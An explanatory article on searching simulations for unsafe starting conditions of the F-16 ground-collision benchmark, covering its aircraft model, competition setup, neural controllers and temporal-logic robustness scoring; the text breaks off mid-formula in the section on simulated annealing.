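# Finding unsafe flight conditions for neural-network-controlled aircraft with surrogate models: the F-16 benchmark

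## What it means to falsify a flight controller

Falsification means searching in simulation for conditions under which a controlled system breaks a stated safety requirement. A falsification tool runs a simulation repeatedly, changes the starting conditions or inputs between runs, and stops when a run breaks the requirement. Engineers use it when real-world tests would be too dangerous, and when the system works well enough that failures are rare. In the yearly ARCH-COMP competition, research groups run these tools on shared test problems, including a car's automatic transmission, a pacemaker and an F-16 fighter (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026).

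*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) introduced the F-16 benchmark, a simulation of the aircraft for other researchers to test. In its hardest task, the aircraft is heading for the ground and an automatic recovery has to pull it up in time. Real F-16s have a ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) that does this, but the benchmark uses simplified recovery code unrelated to the real system's code.

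The controller supplied with the benchmark is not a neural network, but developers have begun to train networks for the same job. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, comes from a concept project at Turkish Aerospace for the Hurjet, a jet trainer. So it matters whether search methods that work on one kind of controller also work on the other.

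### The closed loop

A flight controller reads the aircraft's state many times a second and outputs an action each time. The state is a list of numbers that describe the aircraft's condition, such as airspeed, altitude and the angle of the nose to the horizon. The action is a command, for instance a throttle setting or a deflection of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. The aircraft's physics then determines the next state from the current state and the action, and the cycle repeats.

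The easiest task in the F-16 benchmark, holding a set airspeed, shows the cycle at its smallest. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained a controller for it. The state has two numbers, airspeed and engine power (which follows the throttle with a delay), and the action is a single throttle value between 0 and 1. Say the target is 500 feet per second and the aircraft is flying at 480. The controller opens the throttle. A tenth of a second later the engine has gained a little power and the aircraft a little speed, and those two new numbers are the controller's next input. Six hundred such rounds make a one-minute flight. With s for the state, a for the action, π for the controller and f for the physics, each round is

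aₜ = π(sₜ), then sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

The controller and aircraft simulated together in this way form a closed loop. Each action changes the controller's next input, so a small error can grow. The F-16 is prone to this because its designers made it slightly unstable to improve its agility. Heidlauf and colleagues note that an F-16 left uncontrolled outside its balanced flight condition goes into growing oscillations. The loop also means that a command can only be judged in context. For example, a gentle pull-up is enough to recover from a dive at 10,000 feet, but not from the same dive at 500 feet.

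### Hand-written logic and neural networks

The benchmark's recovery manoeuvre is hand-written logic that waits briefly, rolls until the wings are level, pulls up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon, and gives control back to the pilot. If a requirement is that the pull-up must not begin before the wings are level, a reviewer can check it by finding the line of code that starts the pull-up and reading the condition attached to it. This review establishes that the program does what its designers intended, but it doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss the ground.

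A neural network has no such line. It is a long calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the output to the next layer. A neural-network controller takes the state as input and outputs the action. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) calls this direct neural control. In indirect control, a network only estimates unknown parts of the aircraft's behaviour, and a conventional formula uses the estimate to compute the command.

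Neither kind is new to aviation. NASA and Boeing worked on both with a modified F-15B between 1999 and 2009, and flew the direct kind from 2006 to 2008. Emami and colleagues report that the networks in those flights improved pitch control in tests of structural damage but had mixed results in tests of control-surface faults, with occasional roll oscillations.

Training sets the network's weights. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a simulated system by trial and error while an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase a numerical reward. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts them until the network reproduces the commands of a human operator or an older controller. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, warn that controllers trained in these ways often lack certification and can behave unpredictably. Good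 behaviour during training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in rare cases that training didn't cover.

Reading a network's weights doesn't help much. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that current standards assume a traceable path from each requirement to the code, and that humans can't interpret the weights of a deep network. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, also reports that engineers can't always pick out a part of a network and trace it back to a requirement. Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either. Testers of ordinary code measure how much of the program their tests have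 exercised, because an untested branch may hide a fault. But every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage.

The test has to include the aircraft, because mathematical analysis of the network alone can miss unsafe behaviour. For small networks, such analysis can prove, for example, that a slight change in the input never causes a large change in the output. But a network could pass that check and still let the aircraft fly into the ground, by pulling up smoothly and consistently but too weakly. Elimelech and colleagues consider such isolated checks inadequate when the requirement concerns the whole system, and Paul and colleagues reach the same view for safety-critical aircraft functions.

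### Counterexamples and the search box

A falsification tool only needs to run the closed loop and observe the result. It can treat the controller as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so the same tool can test either a state machine or a neural network.

Falsification also needs a precise requirement. For the F-16 in the ARCH-COMP competition, the requirement is that altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds. A counterexample is an input or starting condition for which the simulation violates the requirement. Other people can check it by rerunning a single simulation, as the competition's organisers do with the inputs that participants submit.

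The search box is the set of ranges the tool may search. In the ARCH-COMP test it has three dimensions: the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. Initial pitch, for example, ranges from 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon. Each point in the box is one starting attitude, and it determines the whole flight because the simulation receives no further input after the start. The unsafe region is the part of the box where flights violate the requirement. It may be one large block, several scattered slivers or empty, and its form is not known when the search starts.

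Researchers choose different boxes. Heidlauf and colleagues proposed test cases that also shift the aircraft's centre of gravity or alter its aerodynamic coefficients, in one case by up to 55 percent. *BEACON* (2024), a paper on a search method of the same name, varies five uncertain quantities on the F-16. Two papers can therefore report opposite results on the F-16 without contradicting each other, because a counterexample in the wider box may lie outside the narrower one.

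Most tools score each flight by its robustness, which measures how far the flight stayed from violating the requirement, and use these scores to search for points where robustness is lower. This guided search can still take many simulations.

A surrogate is a fast model, fitted to past simulations, that predicts the results of new ones. When a single full simulation takes minutes or hours, the tool can test thousands of candidates on the surrogate and run the full simulation only on the few that look dangerous.

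A failure that the surrogate predicts is a counterexample only if it also occurs in the original system. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes the usual safeguard of rerunning the suspected failure on the original system and, if it does not occur there, refitting the surrogate with the new result.

### Any failure, no failure, or how many?

Falsification means looking for any failure in the box, verification means checking that there are none, and estimation means working out how common failures are. It is easy to mistake the result of one for the result of another. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) separate the three tasks in much this way.

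One counterexample settles the falsification question, whereas an unsuccessful search provides only evidence, weak or strong, that no violation exists. If the unsafe region fills one ten-thousandth of the box, a thousand simulations at random points would miss it about 90 percent of the time, and ten thousand would miss it more than a third of the time. A search that follows robustness may do far better, or may get stuck in a part of the box where flights come close to the ground but never touch it. Corso and colleagues say that confidence in a system grows as further sampling turns up no failure, though this doesn't amount to proof. Heidlauf and colleagues say that even for their easiest task, the engine controller with two variables, sampling alone probably can't guarantee that no violation exists.

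Verification means proving that no counterexample exists within a stated set of conditions. The proof must cover every point in that set, including infinitely many that are never simulated, so it generally requires the aircraft's equations and the controller's internals. One common approach computes every state the system could reach and checks whether any is unsafe. Elimelech and colleagues note that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve it for every system. Researchers have had some success with neural controllers that have a known structure or take few inputs. Confusingly, some authors, including Elimelech and colleagues, also use "black-box verification" for simulation searches that don't prove the absence of counterexamples.

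Estimation needs something that the other two can do without, a probability for each starting condition. The failure probability is then

P(fail) = the probability that a flight violates the requirement when its starting condition comes up as often as it would in service.

A controller's failure rate depends on how often flights enter the unsafe region, not just on the region's size. A region that fills 2 percent of the search box may cause one flight in a million to fail if pilots almost never get into those attitudes, or a tenth of all flights if a common training manoeuvre puts the aircraft there. A falsification run doesn't measure this rate, because the tool searches for crashes. Even if 40 of its 100 simulations end in a crash, the controller's failure rate could still be tiny. Estimation methods such as importance sampling also seek out failures, but they weight each one by how likely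 it was to occur.

### Which controller flies the F-16

All three questions are about a particular controller in a particular aircraft. Replacing the controller changes the unsafe region, even when the aircraft, the requirement and the box stay the same.

The F-16 benchmark's stock controller has two levels, neither of which uses a neural network. At the lower level, linear regulators multiply deviations from the desired flight condition by fixed numbers to set the control surfaces. The upper level is a state machine that steps through the recovery manoeuvre. Most published F-16 falsification results, including those from ARCH-COMP, are for this controller.

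Later papers have added neural controllers. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, gave the ground-collision task to a network with about 1,800 parameters, searched over five starting conditions for failures, and used the failures to improve the network. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies reinforcement learning to the F-16 model in a low-altitude corridor, where the aircraft must stay above the ground and below a ceiling. The controller that Beirami and Islam trained controls only the throttle, with the aircraft otherwise held in straight and level flight, so it can't be used to study ground avoidance.

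Some papers include both an F-16 and a neural network, but the network doesn't fly the F-16. In *BEACON*, the neural controller levitates a magnet above an electromagnet. ARCH-COMP also has benchmarks in which neural networks control a magnet and a steam condenser, but the state machine flies its F-16. Sometimes the network is part of the testing tool. CRLFal, which is new to the competition in 2026, trains neural networks to choose inputs that might make another system fail.

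## The F-16 simulation and its ground-collision test

### The real Auto GCAS

The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the real F-16's collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, to prevent crashes of working aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's brain, for example, and a pilot who passes out can't stop the aircraft from turning towards the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of crash.

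The system uses GPS and a digital terrain database. It scans the terrain around the aircraft's projected path and starts a recovery at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. On the F-16, the recovery is a single pre-planned manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5-g pull-up, as Suplisson (2015) explains in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that activated early would interfere with their flying. One design rule in Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* is therefore that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision.

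By the start of 2018, the system had saved six aircraft and seven lives, according to Heidlauf and colleagues. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* now reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, so the higher one may include a more recent save. The two sources may also define a save differently. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with another fighter, the F-22. Lockheed Martin counted one of them as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three.

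Because the benchmark's developers disclaim any link to this system, a crash in the benchmark is no evidence of a fault in Auto GCAS.

### The simulated aircraft

The benchmark's four developers, three of whom worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted to give researchers a harder model than those then common in work on proving aircraft safe. Many of those models treat an aircraft as a single point moving along simple curves. The developers' simulation, which they published in MATLAB and Python, treats the F-16 as a solid body that can move and rotate in every direction.

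Thirteen variables describe the aircraft and its engine:

- Position: distance north, distance east, and altitude.
- Velocity: airspeed, angle of attack (how far the nose points above the oncoming air) and sideslip (how far it points to one side).
- Orientation: roll, pitch and yaw.
- Rotation: the rates of roll, pitch and yaw.
- Engine: current power.

The aircraft's four inputs are the throttle, the elevator, the ailerons on the wings (which roll the aircraft), and the rudder (which turns the nose sideways).

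The simulation uses wind-tunnel measurements to calculate how the air pushes on the aircraft. Engineers set a scale model at various angles in the tunnel and recorded the forces and twisting effects, called moments, on it. NASA released the F-16 data in the late 1970s, as PineTree Labs' *Subsonic F-16* recounts, and they remain one of the fuller public descriptions of a high-performance military aircraft.

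The benchmark can use these data in two forms. The Stevens version keeps them as look-up tables and interpolates between entries. The pitching-moment table has 60 entries, covering 12 angles of attack from −10 to 45 degrees at five elevator settings. For an angle of attack of 7 degrees, the code computes a value two fifths of the way from the 5-degree entry to the 10-degree entry. The Morelli version replaces the tables with polynomials fitted to them.

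The two versions give slightly different aerodynamic coefficients. sayanmitracode's *made F16 stanalone*, a copy of the Python code on a University of Illinois server, contains both. At an angle of attack of 10 degrees, with the elevator centred and no rotation or sideslip, the table gives 0.731 for the coefficient of the force that holds the aircraft up, and the polynomial gives 0.774, a difference of about 6 percent. A pull-up depends on this force, so near the edge of the unsafe region, the same starting condition could end in a crash with one version and a recovery with the other. Anyone reporting a counterexample should therefore state which version produced it.

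### The regulators

The upper level of the stock controller commands a motion, and the lower level works out the control-surface deflections. The command has three parts: an upward acceleration in g, a roll rate about the direction of flight, and the sum of sideways acceleration and yaw rate, which stays at zero in ordinary manoeuvres. The throttle setting passes through to the engine.

The lower level consists of two linear-quadratic regulators, one for the elevator and one for the ailerons and rudder. The regulators multiply deviations by fixed numbers called gains. To find the gains, the designer approximates the aircraft's equations as linear around a steady flight condition, assigns penalties to deviations and to control effort, and computes the gains that minimize the total penalty.

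Each part of the command also has an integrator, which keeps a running total of the difference between the actual and commanded motion. If the aircraft pulls 4 g when commanded to pull 5 g, the total grows and moves the elevator further until the difference disappears. The three integrators increase the number of variables from 13 to 16.

With the gains in sayanmitracode's copy of the code, the elevator angle in degrees is roughly

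δ = −0.75 + 157 (α − 0.039) + 31 q + 39 ∫ (N − N₀) dt.

Here α is the angle of attack in radians, q is the pitch rate in radians per second, N is the upward acceleration in g and N₀ is the commanded value. A positive δ pushes the nose down. Suppose the upper level suddenly commands 5 g more than the aircraft is pulling. After a tenth of a second the integrator has accumulated −0.5, which produces about 19 degrees of nose-up elevator. As the nose rises, the terms in α and q push the other way, which keeps the aircraft from overshooting. The code limits the elevator to 25 degrees in either direction, and a large, sudden command can drive it to that limit.

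The constants −0.75 and 0.039 come from the flight condition the developers designed the regulators around, which is steady, level flight at 502 feet per second and 1,000 feet. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of airspeed, so the same elevator deflection has nearly twice the effect at 700 feet per second. Designers usually compute gains for many flight conditions and blend them as the aircraft's condition changes, a method called gain scheduling. Heidlauf and colleagues left it out for simplicity. The stock controller therefore flies a steep, accelerating dive with gains meant for level flight, and this may cause some of its failures.

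### Why the equations are not smooth

In a smooth equation, a slight change in the state changes the slope of the result only slightly. Several parts of the F-16 model introduce corners into its equations, where the slope changes abruptly, and there are many of them.

The look-up tables produce a corner at every entry, because the slope changes where interpolation moves from one pair of entries to the next. In the code, the air-temperature formula changes at 35,000 feet, above which temperature is constant. The engine behaves differently above 70 percent throttle, where the afterburner comes on. Its delay in following the throttle also depends on the power level. When the throttle setting commands a power above 50 (on a scale of 100) and the engine is still below 50, the code first steers the power towards 60, and later towards the commanded level. The stops on the control surfaces add more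 corners, and the commands change abruptly when the upper level switches mode.

All these changes affect how fast the state moves. The state itself never jumps, as the developers point out in the notes to the code, pheidlauf's *AeroBenchVV*. For instance, altitude and speed stay continuous when the recovery switches from rolling to pulling up.

Corners make proofs harder, because many verification methods bound a system's future from its slopes and must handle each side of a corner separately. They matter less to a falsification tool, which only runs the simulation, but they can cause errors in a surrogate built on the assumption that nearby starting conditions lead to similar flights. Using the polynomials removes only the corners in the aerodynamic tables.

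### The recovery, step by step

The upper level is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few modes and has a stated condition for leaving each. For ground-collision avoidance, its modes follow the stages of the recovery: the delay, the roll to wings level, the 5-g pull-up and the return of control. The aircraft rolls before it pulls up because lift acts at right angles to the wings. At 45 degrees of bank, only about 70 percent of the pull would help raise the nose.

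The aircraft keeps diving during the delay and the roll, so it loses more altitude when either takes longer. A steeper dive also increases the altitude loss, because the pull-up has to turn the aircraft through a larger angle.

The state machine cannot choose a better moment to start the recovery or a different manoeuvre, and it does not take the ground into account. Heidlauf and colleagues suggest, as an extra challenge, finding the boundary between states from which the recovery succeeds and those from which it fails. An aircraft could then start its recovery just before crossing that boundary.

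### Three levels of difficulty

The easiest level is the two-variable airspeed task, in which everything else stays constant. A simple controller sets the throttle in proportion to the difference between actual and target speed. To pass, the aircraft must get within 5 percent of the target speed within 60 seconds. In case 1A, it starts at 10,000 feet and 1,000 feet per second, with a target between 1,200 and 1,220 feet per second. Three of the eight cases set targets of at least 2,200 feet per second, more than twice the speed of sound at their altitudes. The public wind-tunnel data come from subsonic tests, so passing or failing these three cases is weak evidence of how a real F-16 would behave.

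The middle level has seven variables and covers up-and-down motion only. The aircraft flies straight with its wings level while an altitude-hold controller guides it to a target altitude. The g-force on the pilot must stay between −2 and 9 g. Above 9 g, the aircraft may suffer structural damage and the pilot may black out. People tolerate much less negative g, which forces blood into the head, so F-16 pilots who want to descend quickly prefer to roll upside down and pull back on the stick. The altitude-hold controller instead pushes the nose down, and in one published run the aircraft goes below −2 g after half a second.

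The hardest level is ground-collision avoidance with all 16 variables. The main rule is that altitude must never fall below zero, and further limits require the aircraft to stay within the range where the model is valid. The first 16 cases, 3A to 3P, repeat earlier ones with the full model. The cases that test ground-collision avoidance itself start at 3Q, with the aircraft at 3,600 to 3,700 feet, flying at 540 feet per second, banked 45 degrees, its nose 72 degrees below the horizon.

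Case 3Q also shifts the aircraft's centre of gravity by up to 5 percent of its normal value in either direction. Case 3R then varies the initial bank from 0 to 45 degrees, and case 3S adds pitch angles from −72 to −108 degrees, which takes the nose past straight down. Case 3T widens the centre-of-gravity shift to 25 percent.

From 3U on, the cases change the aerodynamic coefficients. Cases 3U to 3X allow changes of up to 40 percent in all six coefficients, three for forces and three for moments, and 3Y allows 45 percent. Case 3Z changes only the moment coefficients, by up to 55 percent. The developers vary the coefficients because their values are approximate and depend on what the aircraft is carrying. A 40 percent change is still severe, because the regulators' gains stay the same while the aircraft responds much more strongly or weakly to each deflection.

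The 2018 paper doesn't say which of these cases the stock controller passes. Dawson and Fan, who later added a neural network to it, report that the controller can't keep the aircraft safe over the whole intended range of starting conditions.

### The competition's version

The ARCH-COMP test requires altitude to stay above zero for 15 seconds. It drops the changes to the aircraft and varies only its initial orientation. Khandait and colleagues give the ranges in radians as [0.2π, 0.2833π] for roll, [−0.4π, −0.35π] for pitch and [−0.375π, −0.125π] for yaw, so the aircraft starts in a steep, banked dive.

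The competition report doesn't give the starting altitude or speed. The best evidence for them is the example code in the documentation (*Examples*) for PSY-TaLiRo, a tool that competes in ARCH-COMP. Tanmay Khandait, one of its developers, led the validation of the 2026 results. The code uses exactly the competition's angles, with a starting altitude of 2,330 feet and a speed of 540 feet per second. But *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), which tests another tool on what appears to be the same problem, gives a starting altitude of 4,040 feet.

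The angle ranges have also changed over the years. *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) lists the same roll range as today but very different pitch and yaw ranges. The table gives the main versions in degrees.

| Test | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Starting altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 benchmark, case 3Q | 45 | −72 | −45 | 3,600 to 3,700 ft |
| 2018 benchmark, case 3S | 0 to 45 | −108 to −72 | −45 | 3,600 to 3,700 ft |
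| ARCH-COMP 2019 | 36 to 51 | −97.2 to −90 | 45 to 67.5 | not stated |
| ARCH-COMP 2026 | 36 to 51 | −72 to −63 | −67.5 to −22.5 | 2,330 ft in PSY-TaLiRo's code |

In the 2019 tests, the aircraft started pointing straight down or slightly past it, so the 2019 and 2026 results come from searches over different ranges of starting conditions. Starting a simulation straight down is also awkward because, at a pitch of exactly −90 degrees, roll and yaw become rotations about the same axis and the standard equations for the angles divide by zero.

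The starting altitude matters a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. If an aircraft pulls up from a dive at constant speed V and a steady load of n g, the altitude it loses before levelling out is

Δh = (V²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where γ is the dive angle and g is 32.2 feet per second squared. For 540 feet per second, 5 g and a 72-degree dive, this comes to about 1,440 feet. From 2,330 feet, that leaves some 890 feet for rolling level and building up the g. The aircraft is losing 514 feet every second, so it has about 1.7 seconds. From 4,040 feet it would have about five seconds.

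The true margin is probably a little different. The aircraft speeds up in the dive, so the pull-up uses more altitude. On the other hand, the code appears to count g from level flight, so a command of 5 would mean 6 g in total and a loss of about 1,170 feet, leaving 2.3 seconds. Either way, a start at 2,330 feet is close to the manoeuvre's limit, and a start at 4,040 feet leaves far more room. A second example in PSY-TaLiRo's documentation seems to have been written with this limit in mind, because it searches starting altitudes between 2,200 and 2,500 feet and tries 500 orientations at each. The starting altitude is probably the most important number for a paper to state when it reports how easily its tool falsifies "the F-16 benchmark".

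The same reasoning suggests that counterexamples should lie near the corner of the box where the pitch is −72 degrees and the roll is 51 degrees, because a steep dive makes the pull-up longer and a large bank angle makes the roll longer. ATheNA, one of the competing tools, uses the same expectation to bias its search towards a large initial roll and a low initial pitch.

Initial yaw should not affect whether the aircraft crashes. It sets the compass direction of the dive, but the simulated ground is flat in every direction, and neither the regulators nor the recovery logic uses the heading. Only two of the search box's three dimensions therefore affect the outcome, so a tool that quickly learns to ignore yaw has an advantage over one that spreads its simulations evenly.

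PSY-TaLiRo's examples also differ from the 2018 description by starting the state machine in its roll mode, apparently skipping the delay. This affects the margin because, at 514 feet per second, even a half-second delay would use up more than a quarter of the 890 feet.

### What the simulation leaves out

The developers describe the models as very simple compared with those aerospace engineers use in practice. The largest omission for a ground-collision test is terrain. The simulated ground is flat and at altitude zero, whereas the real system has to compare the flight path with a terrain database that may contain errors.

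The test also leaves out the decision to intervene, which is much of what makes the real Auto GCAS difficult. Each flight starts with the recovery already due, so a search can find dives from which the manoeuvre fails, but not cases where a system would react too late or interrupt a pilot who was in no danger.

Heidlauf and colleagues suggest adding sensor and actuator models. Without a sensor model, the controller receives the exact state at every moment, with no noise, delay or instrument failure. Without an actuator model, each control surface reaches its commanded angle instantly. Real surfaces take time to move, and in the competition's dive the aircraft loses about 50 feet of altitude every tenth of a second. If the simulated aircraft clears the ground by 30 feet, it could therefore crash from the same starting condition with realistic actuators.

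The data behind the simulation also have limits, starting with the fact that they come from subsonic tests of a scale model. The competition's aircraft starts at 540 feet per second, about half the speed of sound, so speed should be less of a problem there than in the engine cases. Angle of attack could be a bigger problem. The tables stop at 45 degrees, and in sayanmitracode's copy of the code, the lines that would keep the polynomials within that range are inactive. If a violent manoeuvre takes the aircraft beyond that range, the simulation keeps running with forces that aren't based on measurements.

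The 2018 benchmark guards against this with extra limits on the variables, but the competition's formula covers only altitude. A tool could therefore report a counterexample that is valid under the competition's rules but comes from a flight the model can't describe. Anyone using a counterexample to learn about the aircraft should check the angle of attack throughout the flight as well as the minimum altitude.

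*f16 flight dynamics*, a reimplementation tested against the benchmark's Python code, describes the model as a way to test autopilots and analysis methods and makes no claim about its accuracy. The model is good enough for comparing search tools, because every tool is tested on the same simulated aircraft. However, its sensors are perfect and its control surfaces move instantly, so the neural controllers that researchers have since trained on it have no experience with sensor errors or control-surface delays.

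## Turning a safety requirement into a number and searching for its minimum

A tool that searches by robustness needs a rule that turns each simulated flight into a single score, and signal temporal logic (STL) provides one. An engineer writes the requirement as an STL formula, and a program called a monitor computes the score from the formula and the recorded flight.

### The requirement as a formula

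STL formulas describe signals, which are quantities that vary over time, such as altitude. The simplest formula, an atom, compares a signal with a number at one moment, as in "altitude > 0". Larger formulas join atoms with "not", "and" and "or", or apply them over a stretch of time. "Always" requires something to hold at every moment of the stretch, and "eventually" requires it to hold at one moment at least. The F-16 requirement in ARCH-COMP needs one atom and one time operator:

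always[0, 15] (altitude > 0).

The time window is part of the requirement, so an aircraft that hits the ground after 16 seconds satisfies this formula. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. In one run the car peaks at 119.6 inside the window and passes 120 shortly afterwards, which isn't a violation. The F-16's window is long enough for the recovery, because a 5-g pull-up from the competition's dive takes about five seconds.

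### From the formula to a score

In ordinary logic, a formula is either true or false. A flight that clears the ground by 900 feet and one that clears it by 20 feet both make the F-16 formula true, so the result gives a search no reason to look near the second flight. Robustness adds the missing distance. With ρ for robustness, the standard rules are:

- Atom: for "x > c" at time t, ρ = x(t) − c.
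- Not: ρ(not A) = −ρ(A).
- And: ρ(A and B) is the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B).
- Or: ρ(A or B) is the larger of the two.
- Eventually: ρ is the largest value that ρ(A) reaches in the time window.
- Always: ρ is the smallest value that ρ(A) reaches in the time window.

The last rule follows from the rules for "not" and "eventually", because "always A" means the same as "not eventually not A". The robustness of "not A" is −ρ(A), and "eventually" takes the largest value of −ρ(A) over time. The outer "not" reverses the sign of that value, which gives the smallest value of ρ(A).

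For the F-16, the atom's robustness at time t is altitude(t) − 0, or simply the altitude. "Always" then takes the smallest value over the 15 seconds:

ρ = min altitude(t), for t from 0 to 15.

The robustness of a flight is therefore the lowest altitude it reaches, in feet.

Two invented flights both start at 2,330 feet in a 72-degree dive. The first aircraft rolls level in 1.5 seconds and starts to pull up. It falls to 1,310 feet after two seconds, 480 feet after four, and a minimum of 120 feet after about 6.4 before climbing away, so its robustness is 120. The second aircraft starts with a larger bank angle and takes 0.4 seconds longer to roll level. It loses 514 feet a second during that time, so its pull-up happens about 206 feet lower. Its lowest altitude is −86 feet, so its robustness is −86 and its starting attitude is a counterexample.

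An altitude of −86 feet is possible only if the simulation keeps running after the aircraft reaches the ground. If it stopped there, every crash would score about zero, and the tool could still detect crashes but couldn't tell a small violation from a large one. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) treats a score of exactly zero as inconclusive, because "altitude > 0" and "altitude ≥ 0" get the same score even though an aircraft that just touches zero violates only the first.

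The monitor works from recorded samples. Khandait and colleagues list a sample step of 0.01 seconds for the F-16, so a 15-second flight gives 1,501 altitudes, and the monitor picks the smallest. The true low point may fall between two samples, but the aircraft is flying level there, so the error is a small fraction of an inch. For more complicated formulas, DP-TaLiRo, an algorithm that Koll and colleagues describe, fills in a table with a row for each sample and a column for each part of the formula. It starts with the last sample and the smallest parts, and the score for the whole flight ends up in the top left cell.

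### When a requirement mixes feet and g

The full F-16 benchmark also has the limits of −2 and 9 g that Heidlauf and colleagues set for the pilot. If an engineer joins these limits to the altitude requirement with "and", the robustness becomes

ρ = min(lowest altitude, 9 − highest g, lowest g + 2).

This formula compares feet with g as if they were the same kind of quantity. Suppose the g-force in the 120-foot flight ranges from 0.5 to 5.5. The three margins are 120, 3.5 and 2.5, so the robustness is 2.5. Another flight with the same g-forces clears the ground by only 10 feet, and its robustness is also 2.5. Bringing the aircraft 110 feet closer to the ground doesn't lower the number the search is trying to minimize, because with these g-forces altitude affects the robustness only when the clearance is under 2.5 feet.

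Measuring altitude in miles reverses the problem. 120 feet becomes about 0.023, so altitude now determines the score and the g-forces hardly ever affect it. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, explain this scale problem with a car that must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. In STL this requirement is an "or", so its score is the larger of the two margins. The engine's margin can be in the thousands while the speed's is in the tens, and measuring the engine in revolutions per hour makes its margin 60 times larger. Zhang and colleagues note that many industrial requirements have this form, in which an event must trigger a response.

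The choice of units never changes the sign of the robustness, so the counterexamples stay the same, but it affects how easily a search finds them.

One remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its variable. If the altitude margin is divided by the 2,330-foot starting altitude and the g margins by the 11-g width of the permitted range, the 120-foot flight scores 0.05 for altitude and 0.23 for the nearest g limit. Altitude therefore guides the search. But the 2,330-foot scale is a choice, and a different one would change the balance between altitude and g. Corso and colleagues add that the ranges may not be known before testing.

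The competition's F-16 requirement avoids all this because it has only one variable.

### Falsification as minimisation

With a score for every flight, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. If x is a starting condition and B is the search box, the task is to

minimise ρ(x) over all x in B, and stop when ρ(x) < 0.

For the competition's F-16, x consists of the three starting angles. Many other systems receive inputs throughout the simulation. Since a tool can't search over every possible input curve, it usually searches over the values at a few evenly spaced times and interpolates between them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven values for the throttle and three for the brake in their car test, so they search a ten-dimensional box.

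Any negative value means the aircraft violated the requirement, so the search doesn't have to find the true minimum. An engineer may still want to know how bad a failure can get, and some tools can keep searching after the first counterexample.

ρ is hard to minimize because the "min" in its formula can create sharp corners and false minima. Suppose a flight has two low points, one at the bottom of the pull-up and another at the end of the 15 seconds, after the aircraft has begun to sink again. As the starting pitch gets steeper across the box, the first low point drops from 400 feet to 60 and the second rises from −40 feet to 500. Robustness is always the lower of the two, so it rises from −40 to 230 halfway across the box, where the two are equal, then turns sharply and falls to a false minimum of 60.

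A search that starts in the steeper half and only moves downhill ends at 60 feet. It stops at this local minimum because no small change improves on it, even though a counterexample exists at the other end of the box. The corner at 230 feet is also a problem for methods that use slopes, because the downhill directions on its two sides are opposite. The F-16 model has its own corners in its tables, engine and state machine, which can create more local minima and corners like these.

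Some functions also have flat stretches, where the score doesn't change and a search can't tell which way to move. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found this with requirements on a car's gear, which takes only whole-number values. In their main comparison, their tool failed to falsify two of the four gear requirements. The F-16 function is flat in one direction, since yaw shouldn't affect the lowest altitude. Otherwise its shape may be fairly simple, with robustness falling as the dive steepens and the bank angle grows.

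### Choosing the next flight

A direct search method chooses each new flight from the scores of past ones, without building a model of the system. The simplest, uniform random search, doesn't even use the scores and picks every point in the box with equal probability. If the unsafe region fills a fraction p of the box, random search needs 1/p flights on average to find it, or 1,000 when p is one in a thousand. It can't get stuck in a local minimum, and all its flights can run at once on different computers. Researchers use it as a baseline because a more elaborate method should do better than chance.

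Simulated annealing keeps one current point and tries a random change to it. If the new flight scores lower, the search moves there. If it scores higher by an amount Δ, the search still moves with probability

exp(−Δ/T),

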